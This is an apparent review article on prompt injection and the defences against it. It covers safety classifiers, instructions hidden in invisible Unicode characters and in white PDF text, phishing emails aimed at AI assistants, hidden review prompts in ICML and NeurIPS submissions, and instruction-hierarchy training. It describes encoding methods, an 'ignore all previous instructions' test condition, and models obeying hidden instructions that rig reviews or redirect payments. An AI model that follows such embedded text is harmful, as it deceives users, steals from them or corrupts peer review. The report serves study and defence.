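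Their main remedy is an exchange classifier, which reads each part of the answer together with the question. In human testing, attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in about 695,000 queries to the older design and 2 in about 226,000 queries to the new one, roughly half as many per query. With only two finds, this is weak evidence that the new design is more robust, because if the designs were equally robust, the new one would still do at least this well about a quarter of the time.

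The exchange classifier cost about 50 percent more to run than the older pair, so Cunningham and colleagues added a cheap first check. This is a probe, a simple formula applied to the values that the guarded model has already computed:

probability of harm = σ(w · v + b)

Here v is the list of internal values at one token, w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. In training, the sum was averaged over a window of neighbouring tokens so that one unusual token would not flag a whole answer. Only exchanges that look suspicious go to the second stage, which combines a probe with a larger classifier.

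A probe could be especially useful for encoded text because it doesn't need to decode anything. If the model has correctly interpreted a coded request, its internal values should reflect the meaning. A probe would then partly meet Wei and colleagues' demand for safeguards as capable as the model they guard. But harmful requests in an unfamiliar code may produce only a weak signal, as seems to happen in some languages.

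The final system flagged 0.05 percent of real traffic and used 40 times less computation than the exchange classifier. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports about 1 percent added computation, which is consistent with the other figures (23.7 × 1.5 / 40 ≈ 0.9). In over 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody got all eight test questions answered in as much detail as an unguarded model would give.

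A system can have a low overall refusal rate and still refuse much of the harmless encoded text it receives, because few people send any. If one message in 1,000 contains harmless encoded text and the classifiers block half of these, the blocked messages make up only 0.05 percent of all messages, which equals the system's entire refusal rate. Developers can check for this problem by testing harmless encoded messages separately, as Maskey and colleagues did.

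Determined experts may still get past the classifiers. Specialists outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for an earlier two-stage version without probes, though this took substantial effort and automated tools. The classifiers in these tests also cover only weapons of mass destruction. An encoded command to forward someone's email falls outside their constitution, so they would probably allow it even if they decoded it correctly.

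## Instructions in invisible Unicode characters

Someone checking a document can't see an instruction written in invisible characters, but a language model may still receive all of it. A Base64 string, by contrast, at least looks odd to the person checking.

### What the characters are for

Some Unicode characters have no shape or width of their own. The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard, calls them "default ignorable", meaning that software should display nothing for them unless it supports their special function. That function is often to change how neighbouring characters look. The Consortium's *Display of Unsupported Characters* lists several kinds, including joiners, marks that set the direction of text, and the soft hyphen, which shows where a word may break at the end of a line.

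The zero-width joiner combines the characters on either side of it. Several Indic scripts need it for certain letter combinations, such as the one at the start of Sri Lanka's name in Sinhala. The non-joiner keeps letters apart, and standard Persian spelling uses it inside many verbs. Emoji rely on the joiner too. In an example from The Eclectic Light Company's *Invisible Unicode and compound emoji* (2024), a woman emoji, a joiner and a rocket emoji combine into one woman astronaut emoji.

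Tag characters, another invisible set, were originally intended to label the language of a text. The Unicode Consortium's *Chapter 23* calls that use deprecated, but the flag emoji of England, Scotland and Wales still each consist of a black flag followed by tag characters that identify the country.

### Why a tokenizer keeps them

Unicode's rule about ignoring these characters applies only to displaying text, so it doesn't cover tokenizers. If a tokenizer deleted them, it would break up emoji and misspell words before the model received the text. Many tokenizers split any character missing from their vocabulary into bytes, so a single invisible character can become as many as four tokens.

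Li, Eichler and colleagues (2026), in *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, tested 130 invisible characters on ten tokenizers. Nine kept all of them, and the tenth, from a small Google model, ignored six. GPT-4o's tokenizer turned 64 of the 130 into four tokens each. The researchers also rebuilt six procedures that developers use to clean training text. Five removed none of the characters and one removed seven, so models probably encounter these characters in training.

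### Reverse CAPTCHA

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that people can solve and programs supposedly can't. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) tested whether models would follow instructions that people can't see. Graves wrote 30 trivia questions and hid an instruction in each to give a particular wrong answer. He encoded the instructions with two families of invisible characters. Each letter took several zero-width characters or one tag character.

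The system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions to the model, gave one of four levels of hint:

- It gave no hint.
- It named the invisible characters and stated that they encoded a hidden instruction.
- It also explained how to decode them.
- It gave the same explanation, but the hidden text now told the model to ignore all previous instructions.

Adding 30 control questions without hidden text brought the total to 270 cases. Each of five models answered every case at least three times with a tool for running Python and at least three times without it, producing 8,308 outputs. An answer counted as compliance only if it contained the hidden answer and not the correct one.

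The table shows compliance averaged over both families and all four hint levels. The paper's text ranks the models by the rates in the last column, which it also describes as results with tools.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Rate in the text's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% | 47.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% | 30.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% | 25.0% |
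| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% | 10.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.9% |

The last two columns should match but don't. The rates in the ranking are close to the average of the other two columns, so Graves probably pooled the runs with and without tools by mistake. The order of the models is the same either way. The study is a single-author preprint, and this discrepancy is a reason to wait for a replication before relying on the exact figures.

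Tools helped because a model can write a short program to decode the characters, as it can with Base64. But the hints mattered at least as much. When there was no hint, compliance was at most 1.1 percent without tools and between 0 and 11 percent with them. With tools, Sonnet complied with an average of 71.2 percent of the hidden instructions. Since a quarter of them came without a hint, it must have complied with more than 90 percent of the rest.

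The high rates therefore measure whether a model can decode invisible text when told it is there and, in most cases, how to read it. They are weak evidence of whether a model would obey such text in an ordinary document. The hint also came from the system prompt, which a model is supposed to trust, so a model could reasonably conclude that the operator wanted it to follow the hidden instruction. Graves similarly interprets the results with hints as measuring capability and those without hints as measuring "spontaneous susceptibility".

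He argues that the hinted cases still reflect a real threat, because an attacker who writes the description of a tool or plug-in can put decoding instructions in a model's prompt. That is possible, but an attacker with that much access has less need for a hidden channel. The rates without hints are the relevant ones for an attacker who can only send an email or edit a web page.

Even those rates may not carry over to instructions hidden in documents. The hidden text was part of the user's own question, so a model had some reason to treat it as the user's wish, and it only asked for a harmless word in reply. A model might be less likely to follow an instruction, hidden in an email, to forward the user's files. But the scoring may have missed some compliance, since it marked only 62 to 90 percent of answers to the control questions as correct. Graves attributes this partly to long replies that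 the scoring program couldn't match. Even a rate of 11 percent is high if an attacker can try many times.

### Different characters for different models

When given tools and a hint about the characters, Opus followed every ordinary instruction in tag characters but only 48 to 68 percent of those in zero-width characters. GPT-5.2 followed about 70 percent of the zero-width instructions and almost none of the tag instructions. Graves suspects that the two companies' tokenizers represent the characters differently.

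OpenAI may instead remove tag characters before the model receives them. Li and colleagues asked three public chatbots to repeat text containing each of their 130 characters. DeepSeek's chatbot returned all of them, and so did Mistral's Le Chat when the text was typed in. ChatGPT returned 32 from typed text and 33 from a file, which is about what it would return if it dropped Unicode's 97 tag characters and kept the other 33. This is only an inference from the numbers, and Graves used OpenAI's programming interface, which may filter text differently from the chatbot.

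Another comparison in the study is misleading. Sonnet complied more often when the hidden text included a command to ignore previous instructions (59.6 percent, against 43.7 percent for ordinary wording), while GPT-5.2 complied less often (6.1 against 11.8 percent). However, hidden text with this command always came with the full decoding hint, whereas the figures for ordinary wording appear to include cases with a partial hint or none. Counting only cases with the full hint, GPT-5.2's rate for ordinary wording would be about 17 percent. The command therefore probably reduced GPT-5.2's compliance by more than the reported figures suggest, and the hints may entirely explain Sonnet's higher compliance.

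### What turns up in real email

On 7 October 2026, the security company Barracuda described phishing emails aimed at both recipients and their AI assistants. According to Infosecurity Magazine, one looked like internal correspondence and carried a password-protected attachment, with the password in the email. If the recipient overlooked the email, a hidden instruction could make an assistant summarising the inbox present the message as legitimate or urgent.

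In another example from Barracuda, an invoice contained hidden instructions for the assistant to add a false priority task that changed a supplier's payment details. Dynamic Business' *The new phishing trick aimed at the AI reading your inbox* also describes hidden prompts for assistants to enter a supposed maintenance mode and reveal their configuration, and for coding assistants to insert code that steals passwords.

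This is evidence that criminals are trying the method, but Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was. It's weak evidence about invisible Unicode, because Infosecurity Magazine doesn't say which hiding method the phishing email used. Zero-width characters are one of four that Barracuda found frequently, along with Base64, HTML comments and text hidden by styling. The magazine also doesn't report that any assistant obeyed the email.

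Microsoft (2026) built a filter to find emails with instructions hidden in tag characters. The first version kept catching the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales. After these were excluded, most of the remaining matches were harmless, such as traces left by email-security software and messages from researchers testing the technique. Instructions hidden in tag characters seem to have been rare in the email that Microsoft handled, although the filter did not cover zero-width characters.

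On 9 February 2026, the number of flagged messages jumped from about 21,000 a day to more than 1.3 million. It peaked at 2.37 million and stayed high on weekdays for about three months. Nearly all of these messages offered business loans and credit, and the ones the researchers sampled contained no instructions to an AI. The senders had put an invisible character in the middle of words such as "funding" to get the messages past keyword filters and classifiers.

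The trick probably didn't work well against Microsoft, which reports that other protections, such as checks on sender and link reputation, flagged over 99 percent of the messages. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) describes a related method in more than a million retail-themed phishing emails, whose hidden text was also meant to mislead spam filters. On this evidence, criminals have so far used hidden characters and text far more to evade filters than to instruct AI assistants.

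### Marks that trace training data

Invisible characters can also help authors find out whether someone has fine-tuned a model on their documents. Li and colleagues developed a way to do this using only the model's replies.

The author receives a set of random marks, each made of invisible characters and split into a cue and a reply, and inserts one of them throughout their documents, leaving the rest unused. The cue and the reply go into neighbouring parts of a document, so a model trained on it may learn to produce the reply after the cue. Later, the author gives the model text containing the cue, checks whether the reply appears in its output, and repeats the test with the unused marks.

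The unused marks make the result usable as evidence. If the model never trained on the documents, the author's mark is no more likely than any other to get the highest score. With K marks in total, its chance of doing so is therefore at most 1/K, or 1 percent for 100 marks.

In the main test, the researchers fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Mistral models on 1,000 blog posts, poems or news articles, 40 or 60 of which carried a mark. The method detected 29 of 30 marks (96.7 percent). In more than 100,000 attempts, the models never produced the reply linked to an unused mark.

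An author can detect even a weak effect by prompting the model many times. With 30 marked news articles, Mistral gave the reply to only 3.9 percent of prompts. But the articles provided about 120 different prompts, and if these are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.961¹²⁰, or less than 1 percent. With very few marked documents, the method often finds nothing, and the researchers don't claim that it works for pretraining.

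The marks survived typing errors and a change to lower case, but paraphrasing the documents removed them completely. Anyone who knows about the marks can also delete the characters. The marks are therefore useful against a careless developer but not a determined one. If a developer follows security advice and strips invisible characters from a chatbot's input, this also removes the cue, so the author can no longer test the model behind the chatbot.

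### Stripping the characters

Graves, Microsoft and Barracuda all recommend removing suspicious invisible characters before a model processes the text. This takes little compute and, unlike a classifier, doesn't depend on recognising what the hidden text means. If a provider cleans the text once, before it reaches the safety classifier and the model, neither receives the hidden instruction, and words split by invisible characters, such as "funding", are rejoined.

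The harm to legitimate text depends on which invisible characters the provider removes. Deleting every tag character would turn the flags of England, Scotland and Wales into plain black ones, but a filter can easily exempt valid flags. Microsoft found no other routine use of tag characters in ordinary email, so there is little reason not to remove the rest.

Zero-width characters are harder to filter safely. Removing joiners splits the woman astronaut emoji into a woman and a rocket and, more seriously, misspells some words in Sinhala or Persian. A model that already handles typing errors less well in some languages would then receive errors that the user never made. Graves therefore advises against removing all zero-width characters and suggests targeting the patterns that hidden messages produce.

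Ordinary writing differs from hidden messages in ways that software can check. A joiner normally appears alone between two emoji or two letters of a script that uses it, whereas a hidden two-word instruction in Graves's test took almost a hundred zero-width characters in a row. An attacker could avoid long runs by scattering the characters through the text, as the marks for tracing training data do. But a joiner has no function between two English letters, so a filter could keep joiners only where they have a function between the neighbouring characters. Nobody seems to have measured how many hidden messages such a rule would miss, or how often it would damage legitimate text in less common scripts.

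Some software makes the characters visible instead of deleting them. When Li and colleagues uploaded their text to Le Chat as a file, Le Chat returned each invisible character as a printed code. These codes help a person notice the hidden text, but they preserve its information, so a model could still decode the message.

Microsoft also uses a method that doesn't rely on lists of characters. Its email filter can take a picture of a message, extract the visible text and analyse that, so it works from what the recipient would see. An assistant could do the same, but it would need more computation and would occasionally misread letters.

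Stripping invisible characters doesn't remove white text in a PDF or comments in an email's HTML, and an old list of characters may miss new sets. Graves also suggests flagging programs that a model writes to decode invisible characters, but programmers use the same functions for ordinary work with text, so that check would produce many false alarms. As with encoded text, the filter should also cover whatever an agent's tools return.

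### What vendors filter, and whom they hold responsible

In 2025, the security company FireTail tested several chatbots with hidden tag characters. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* reports that Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek were vulnerable, while ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Claude were not. A researcher had used tag characters in 2024 to extract personal information from Copilot, so its result may reflect a later fix.

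Differences between the tests may explain why Claude resisted in FireTail's tests while Claude models complied most often in Reverse CAPTCHA. The Claude models' high rates in Reverse CAPTCHA came from runs with hints, and FireTail tested finished products, which may filter text that the programming interface lets through. A company that builds its own assistant on a model can't assume that its assistant has the same protection as the model developer's chatbot.

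*ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, by FireTail's researcher vict0ni, describes a calendar invitation containing hidden characters. The user sees an ordinary title such as "Meeting", but Gemini, which can read the user's calendar, also processes the hidden text and may report false details. Google declined to fix the problem. TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue* and Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025) report that Google classed the attack as social engineering (the manipulation of people) and placed the responsibility on the user.

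This makes some sense if the assistant only summarises text, since the harm then occurs when a person believes the summary and acts on it. But the person can't see the characters and has no practical way to check for them, whereas Google could remove tag characters. Doing so would break only three flag emoji, which Google could easily exempt. The argument fails for an assistant that can send messages or change a calendar on its own, because no person has to be deceived.

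Other companies accept more of the responsibility. Microsoft's email security product includes protection against hidden instructions. ActiveCampaign, the marketing service that delivered the loan offers, told Microsoft that its moderation system gives a message the same verdict with or without invisible characters, and treats heavy use of them as suspicious in itself.

Customers can check some of this themselves by giving an assistant harmless text that contains invisible characters and asking it to repeat the text, as Li and colleagues did. Typed text, files and emails need separate tests, since Le Chat handled a file differently from typed text. Characters that come back intact must have reached the model, but missing characters don't prove that the service filters its input, because it may have removed them only from the reply.

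## Hidden instructions in the papers submitted to ICML 2026

An author can hide an instruction in a document with ordinary letters by making them white on a white page or too small to notice. Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (July 2025) reported such text in 17 preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. The lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries, including Waseda University in Japan, KAIST in South Korea and Columbia University in the United States. The hidden text was one to three sentences long and instructed AI tools to praise the paper or leave out its weaknesses.

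### What the page shows and what the file contains

A PDF contains instructions for drawing each page, along with text that software can search, copy or read aloud. A person sees only the drawn page. A program that prepares the file for a language model often extracts the text and ignores its colour and size, so the model also receives white letters that a person can't see on a white page.

The displayed and extracted text can differ even more, because a font inside the file can draw one letter in the shape of another. *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the stored word "model" appears on the page as "human".

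According to statmodeling's *Hey, Neurips and ICML. Time to do some scraping of your submissions*, researchers described hidden instructions to AI reviewers in late 2024 to expose this weakness in AI review. Blog of the APA's *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025) explains that anyone can check many preprints on arXiv for such instructions by downloading the source files, where the command that turns the text white is visible.

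### The authors' defence and ICML's ruling

A KAIST professor who co-wrote one of the papers told Nikkei that the hidden prompt was inappropriate and that the paper would be withdrawn from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). A Waseda professor defended the practice as a check on "lazy reviewers" who use AI even though many conferences forbid it.

Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, counted 18 papers with hidden instructions and rejected the defence that these were meant to catch careless reviewers, because the instructions consistently served the authors' interests. An author who only wanted to catch such reviewers could have asked for an unusual but neutral word. Asking for praise is a poor test because a favourable review doesn't prove that a model wrote it.

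On 11 July 2025, ICML added a statement to its *Publication Ethics* that hiding a prompt in a paper to get a favourable review is scientific misconduct. Reviewers were not allowed to use language models, but ICML compares hiding such a prompt to offering a bribe, which is wrong even though the reviewer isn't supposed to accept it. The organisers found a handful of cases among the accepted papers. They reported the authors to ICML's board but didn't reject the papers, because the conference was about a week away. The statement also allows hidden prompts that are meant to detect reviewers' use of language models, and ICML used such prompts in 2026.

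### Two phrases from a dictionary of 170,000

ICML 2026 received 24,661 papers and had two policies for reviewers. The conservative policy banned language models entirely, while the permissive one allowed them for understanding papers and polishing reviews. The ban applied only to reviewers who had chosen it or had said either policy was fine.

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers checked compliance. They compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. They then added an instruction to the PDF, invisible to a person reading the page, that told a language model to include both phrases in its review. If a review contained both, a person checked it, partly to make sure that the reviewer wasn't just reporting the hidden text.

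The organisers didn't use general detectors of AI-written text. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) argues that such detectors can't reliably tell whether an LLM polished a review or generated it.

The check identified 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed to the ban. Of these reviewers, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, whom authors nominate to review other papers in return for having their own reviewed. ICML warns that reviewers who fail in their duties may have all their papers rejected, and it rejected 497 papers, about 2 percent of all submissions, for this reason. It also deleted the 795 reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had used language models for more than half of their reviews.

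### The odds of a false accusation

With tens of thousands of reviews, even a very rare coincidence could lead to a false accusation. The organisers therefore wanted a low family-wise error rate, which is the chance of wrongly flagging at least one honest review. Their method comes from Rao and colleagues.

Take an honest review as fixed, and suppose that it happens to contain n phrases from a dictionary of W. If the organisers draw one phrase at random, without regard to the review, the chance that it is one of those n is n/W. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so

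chance of any false flag ≤ (n₁ + n₂ + n₃ + …) / W

where each n belongs to one review. The proof makes no assumption about how people write, so a reviewer who happens to write like a chatbot is still protected.

A standard alternative, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of reviews. Rao and colleagues tested their method on 10,022 reviews from 2021, before ChatGPT, with a dictionary of 109,989 made-up citations. For a family-wise error rate of 5 percent, the correction would allow each review a 0.05/10,022 chance of being wrongly flagged, or about 1 in 200,000. Even a review that contains only one of the citations has a 1 in 109,989 chance of a match, which is above that limit, so the correction would never flag anything.

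The sum is less strict because most honest reviews contain none of the citations. These reviews contained an average of 0.032 citations each, or about 320 in total, which gives a limit of 320/109,989, or 0.3 percent. If the total is too high, the organisers can discard the most common phrases, or the reviews with the most matches, before checking which phrase belongs to which paper. With the limit set at 1 percent, the method found all 100 machine-written reviews the researchers had added and wrongly flagged none of the others.

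ICML used two phrases, which reduces the risk much further. The next table assumes that each of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban contained eight phrases from the dictionary.

| Phrases drawn for each paper | Chance of a match for one honest review | Expected false matches in 53,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| One | 8 / 170,000, or 1 in 21,250 | 2.5 |
| Two | (8 × 7) / (170,000 × 169,999), or 1 in 516 million | 0.0001 |

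If the organisers looked for only one phrase, they could expect to accuse two or three honest reviewers. Looking for two gives a family-wise error rate of 0.0001, the same as Agarwal and colleagues report. They don't show their calculation, and the figure of eight phrases per review is just the one that reproduces their result. Even if every review contained 20 phrases, the error rate would be at most 0.0007.

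This figure covers only coincidence. It doesn't show how much a reviewer relied on the model, and the organisers say they are not judging the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions.

### Why 795 is a lower bound

The check catches a reviewer only if several things happen. The reviewer has to give the PDF to a model and use its output in the review, the model has to follow the hidden instruction, and both phrases have to survive any editing. If N reviews broke the ban, then

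795 ≈ N × s × c × k

where s is the share in which the reviewer used a model's text based on the PDF, c is the share of those in which the model complied, and k is the share of those that kept both phrases.

Only c is known even roughly. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most frontier models followed the instruction more than 80 percent of the time. If c is 0.8, N would be about 2,000 when s × k is 0.5, but about 10,000 when it is 0.1. We can't tell from the 795 flagged reviews which is closer. The value of c in practice is also uncertain, because it depends on which models reviewers chose and perhaps on how those models read PDFs.

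The tests by Rao and colleagues give some idea of k. When another model paraphrased the review, an invented citation survived 94 to 100 percent of the time and a technical term 81 to 95 percent, but a prescribed opening sentence never did. A reviewer who knew about the phrases could also delete them, and the method was public for almost the whole review period.

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives other evidence that the true number was much higher. In an anonymous survey after the reviews, 165 of 732 reviewers under the ban (22.5 percent) said they had used a language model. The 506 reviewers ICML caught were only 4 or 5 percent of those under the ban. The survey doesn't give the true number either, because its respondents were volunteers and it excluded reviewers ICML had caught. It also counts people who only polished their own sentences or asked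 for help understanding a paper, uses that the hidden phrases would usually miss.

Kim and colleagues also ran a sample of reviews through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. It classified only about half of the reviews covered by the ban as entirely human-written. Pangram makes mistakes, but they would have to be very common to explain that result.

### The dispute over NeurIPS 2026

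NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, used hidden prompts later in 2026. It forbids reviewers from uploading papers to chatbots because this breaches confidentiality, but lets them use chatbots for background research. Several reviewers objected, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026).

Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, found the prompts when he converted a PDF to a Word document, without using a chatbot. He thought the authors had planted the text and initially rejected the paper, changing his mind only when he found prompts in a second one. He argued that setting a trap for reviewers on the presumption of bad faith damages the trust that reviewing depends on. The organisers say they have told reviewers who contacted them not to penalise the papers. But reviewers who don't ask may still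 penalise them, particularly since ICML taught researchers to treat hidden requests for praise as misconduct.

Sara Atito of the University of Surrey called the prompts a poor mechanism that blames reviewers and does not address the larger problems of peer review. Many ICML reviewers would probably agree that these larger problems exist, since they often gave workload as a reason for breaking the rules.

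Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML and co-wrote the paper behind it, defends the method as feasible and effective. He told The Transmitter that he had hardly ever seen such strong support for anything in peer review, because people were tired of colleagues who paste in generated reviews without any effort. ICML's reviewers had explicitly agreed to the ban, which weakens the complaint about trust.

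NeurIPS may not protect honest reviewers as well as ICML does. The Transmitter gives "The claims of the paper" as one of NeurIPS's telltale phrases, and Atito found the same prompt in all four of her papers. If the phrases were also the same, a reviewer who often writes "The claims of the paper" could match every time, and the guarantee based on random choice would not apply. NeurIPS declined to discuss the prompts in detail because it said doing so would make them less effective.

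The evidence favours critics who doubt that such bans improve decisions. ICML randomly moved 10 percent of the papers whose authors accepted either policy to the conservative one. It accepted 27.0 percent of these papers and 26.5 percent of the rest, and the average scores were almost identical. However, many reviewers ignored the ban, so the trial measured the effect of the policy rather than the effect of using language models. It also did not test whether a ban protects confidentiality, which is NeurIPS's stated reason for having one.

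The method may not work for long. argmin's *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man* predicts that reviewers will check for watermarks before they upload a paper. Some ICML reviewers praised the method but said it was already obsolete.

### Hidden prompts in four languages

ICML's prompts asked for two harmless phrases. Theocharopoulos, Kulkarni and Magimai.-Doss (2025), in *Multilingual Hidden Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM-Based Academic Reviewing*, tested whether hidden text could also change a model's verdict. They took 484 papers accepted by ICML and added white text to the first page of each, telling the reviewer in English, Japanese, Chinese or Arabic to reject the paper and give it a low score. A Llama 3 model running on a laptop then scored each version out of 10 and chose a decision from "strong reject" to "strong accept".

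| Language of the hidden text | Average change in score | Papers with a harsher decision | Papers that went from accepted to not accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −6.16 | 99.2% | 52.5% |
| Japanese | −5.20 | 99.0% | 52.3% |
| Chinese | −4.20 | 88.0% | 51.9% |
| Arabic | −0.05 | 19.8% | 18.4% |

The paper describes the last column as a share of the papers that the model had first rated acceptable, but its formula divides by all 484 papers. Nearly every decision became harsher with hidden English text, so the model had probably accepted just over half of the papers at first, and the hidden text reversed almost all of these acceptances. The attack was therefore more effective than the paper's description suggests.

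Theocharopoulos and colleagues suggest that the Arabic text failed because models learn to follow instructions mostly in English. The software that extracted the text may also have garbled the Arabic letters, which run from right to left and change shape depending on their position in a word.

With the Arabic instruction, the average score hardly moved and no accepted paper fell to "strong reject", so the model seems not to have followed the instruction. Yet it no longer accepted about a third of the papers it had accepted before. Its decisions were probably so unstable that almost any added sentence could change them, much as harmless padding changed answers in Brittlebench. Adding a harmless hidden sentence to each paper would have shown how much of the effect came from the instruction.

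These results show that hidden text can completely control a weak reviewer, in this case a model that received only the first 6,000 characters of each paper and had to answer in two lines without giving reasons. The researchers don't claim that any conference decides this way, and they didn't test requests for praise, the kind of instruction authors actually hide.

### A sixth problem on a five-question quiz

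A small experiment from November 2026 tested more recent assistants. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) gave Claude and OpenAI's coding assistant Codex an algebra quiz with five questions and an optional challenge, and asked for a complete answer sheet. A second version of the quiz looked identical on the page, but its extractable text contained a sixth problem, t² − 11t + 24 = 0, and several instructions aimed at AI systems.

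With the ordinary quiz, neither assistant added a problem. With the altered one, both solved the sixth problem correctly (t = 3 or t = 8) and said that it wasn't on the printed page. Neither obeyed the hidden instructions to identify itself, sign the work or repeat an odd phrase. Codex wrote that it was treating notes addressed to AI as content, not as instructions.

Howard concludes that hidden text can expand a task even when an assistant refuses explicit commands. A defence that searches for suspicious commands would miss the sixth problem, because it resembles any other quiz question. The assistants' choice was fairly reasonable, though, because the user had asked for a complete answer sheet, a missing question could be a printing error, and both assistants disclosed what they had found. The same behaviour would be more worrying in an agent that acts without telling anyone, for example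 by paying an extra line on an invoice. Howard ran each assistant only once per version, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often.

### Reading the page as an image

One defence is to have the model read a picture of each page instead of the stored text, as Microsoft's email filter does with messages. White text then disappears, and a word disguised by its font appears as a person would see it. Very small text becomes illegible at moderate resolution. At 150 dots per inch, ordinary 10-point type is about 21 pixels high, but 1-point type is about 2 pixels, too few to form letters. This defence would probably have kept the sixth quiz problem from reaching the assistants.

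This works only if the system discards the stored text. Some systems may give a model both the picture and the extracted text, so the hidden instruction still reaches the model. Reading errors also matter more in a mathematics paper than in an email, because one misread subscript can change the meaning.

Rao and colleagues expect that reading papers as images will defeat white text and disguised fonts, but text that is technically visible remains a problem. They suggest that small print in a language few reviewers read could get around this defence. Software might also read faint text that a person would overlook.

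Software could read the words from the picture, compare them with the stored text and show the user any large difference. This would be more informative than discarding one version. The software would have to allow for misread formulas and for scanned documents, which often have an invisible text layer that makes them searchable. A conference could run this check on every submission before sending it to reviewers, in line with Lin's call for screening at submission portals.

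Such screening would have been useful well after the ICML ruling. In November 2026, Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reported that prompts for AI reviewers had appeared in published papers. Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026) describes one such paper, which Taylor & Francis retracted from a biomechanics journal after its authors confirmed inserting the instructions.

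Image reading protects a model from authors who hide requests for praise, but it also removes the phrases that conference organisers hide, so a reviewer who breaks the ban by using such a model would escape detection. If assistants widely adopt image reading, methods like ICML's will stop working.

Authors can also influence an AI reviewer without hiding anything. Gal (2026) reports in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* that rewording only the abstract, without changing its scientific content, raised ratings by an average of 1.31 points out of 10 with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini. The rewording took about five minutes and cost about a dollar per paper. Neither page images nor a comparison with the stored text would reveal the rewording, because the new abstract is visible to readers.

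## Why models take embedded text for an instruction

A hidden instruction does harm only if the model follows it rather than treating it as part of the document. Models often follow such instructions because nothing in their input firmly separates text to obey from text to process.

### One stream of text

An assistant that answers a question about a web page works with text from several sources. The developer writes a system message with the task and the rules, the user asks the question, and a tool returns the page. The model adds its own replies and, in many systems, the reasoning it writes before each reply. Software joins all of this into one sequence of tokens, with role tags marking where each part begins and ends.

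The tags started as a formatting trick. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, recall that an early language model given "What is 1+1?" might have continued with "What is 2+2?", because it only extended the text. People got answers by typing "User:" before the question and "Assistant:" after it. Developers later replaced these labels with formal tags that their software inserts. They also came to rely on the tags for security, since a model should treat a request in user tags as having authority that a sentence in a web page lacks.

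The words between the tags carry no mark of their source. "Delete" starts with the same vector in a user's request and in a web page, so whether the model acts on it has to depend on the surrounding tokens, including the tag.

### Training models to rank instructions

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) proposed training models to rank instructions by their source. The system message comes first, then the user, then the model's own outputs, then text from tools. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one from the higher-ranked source.

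A model should still follow lower-ranked instructions that don't conflict with higher-ranked ones. If the system message tells the model to act as a car salesman, it should speak Spanish when the user asks, but it shouldn't agree to sell a car for a dollar. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI made two kinds of training example to teach this. In one, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in Spanish" into pieces, placed the pieces at different ranks, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. In the other, they added a conflicting instruction and trained the model to answer as if it had never received it. After this training, a model asked to translate a text that contains a command should translate the command rather than follow it. For web pages, they treated every instruction in the page as one to ignore, whether or not it conflicted with a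 higher-ranked one.

Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples and compared it with a version trained without them. Robustness improved by up to 63 percent, and by up to 34 percent on kinds of attack deliberately left out of the training, including jailbreaks. Describing the ranking in the system message, without the training, helped much less. However, the trained model refused more harmless requests on two tests designed to provoke such mistakes. The researchers expected that powerful attacks would probably still succeed.

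Later papers have refined the training. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels and makes the penalty depend on how serious a violation is. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) takes pairs of text-processing instructions and runs a program for each to produce a preferred and a rejected answer.

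### A probe for who is speaking

Ye and colleagues describe two reasons a model can resist an injection. It may detect that the text came from a web page and ignore any command there, however the attacker words it. Or it may refuse because the command resembles attacks from its training, in which case a new kind of attack can still succeed. The refusal looks the same either way, so they examined the models' internal values.

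They trained probes, simple formulas like the one in Anthropic's newer classifiers, to estimate which role tag surrounds a token:

probability of role r = exp(w_r · h + b_r) / (sum of exp(w_s · h + b_s) over all roles s)

Here h is the list of internal values at the token, and each role has its own learned weights w and constant b. Ye and colleagues call the probability for the reasoning role "CoTness", after "chain of thought", a common name for a model's written reasoning. "Userness" is the probability for the user role.

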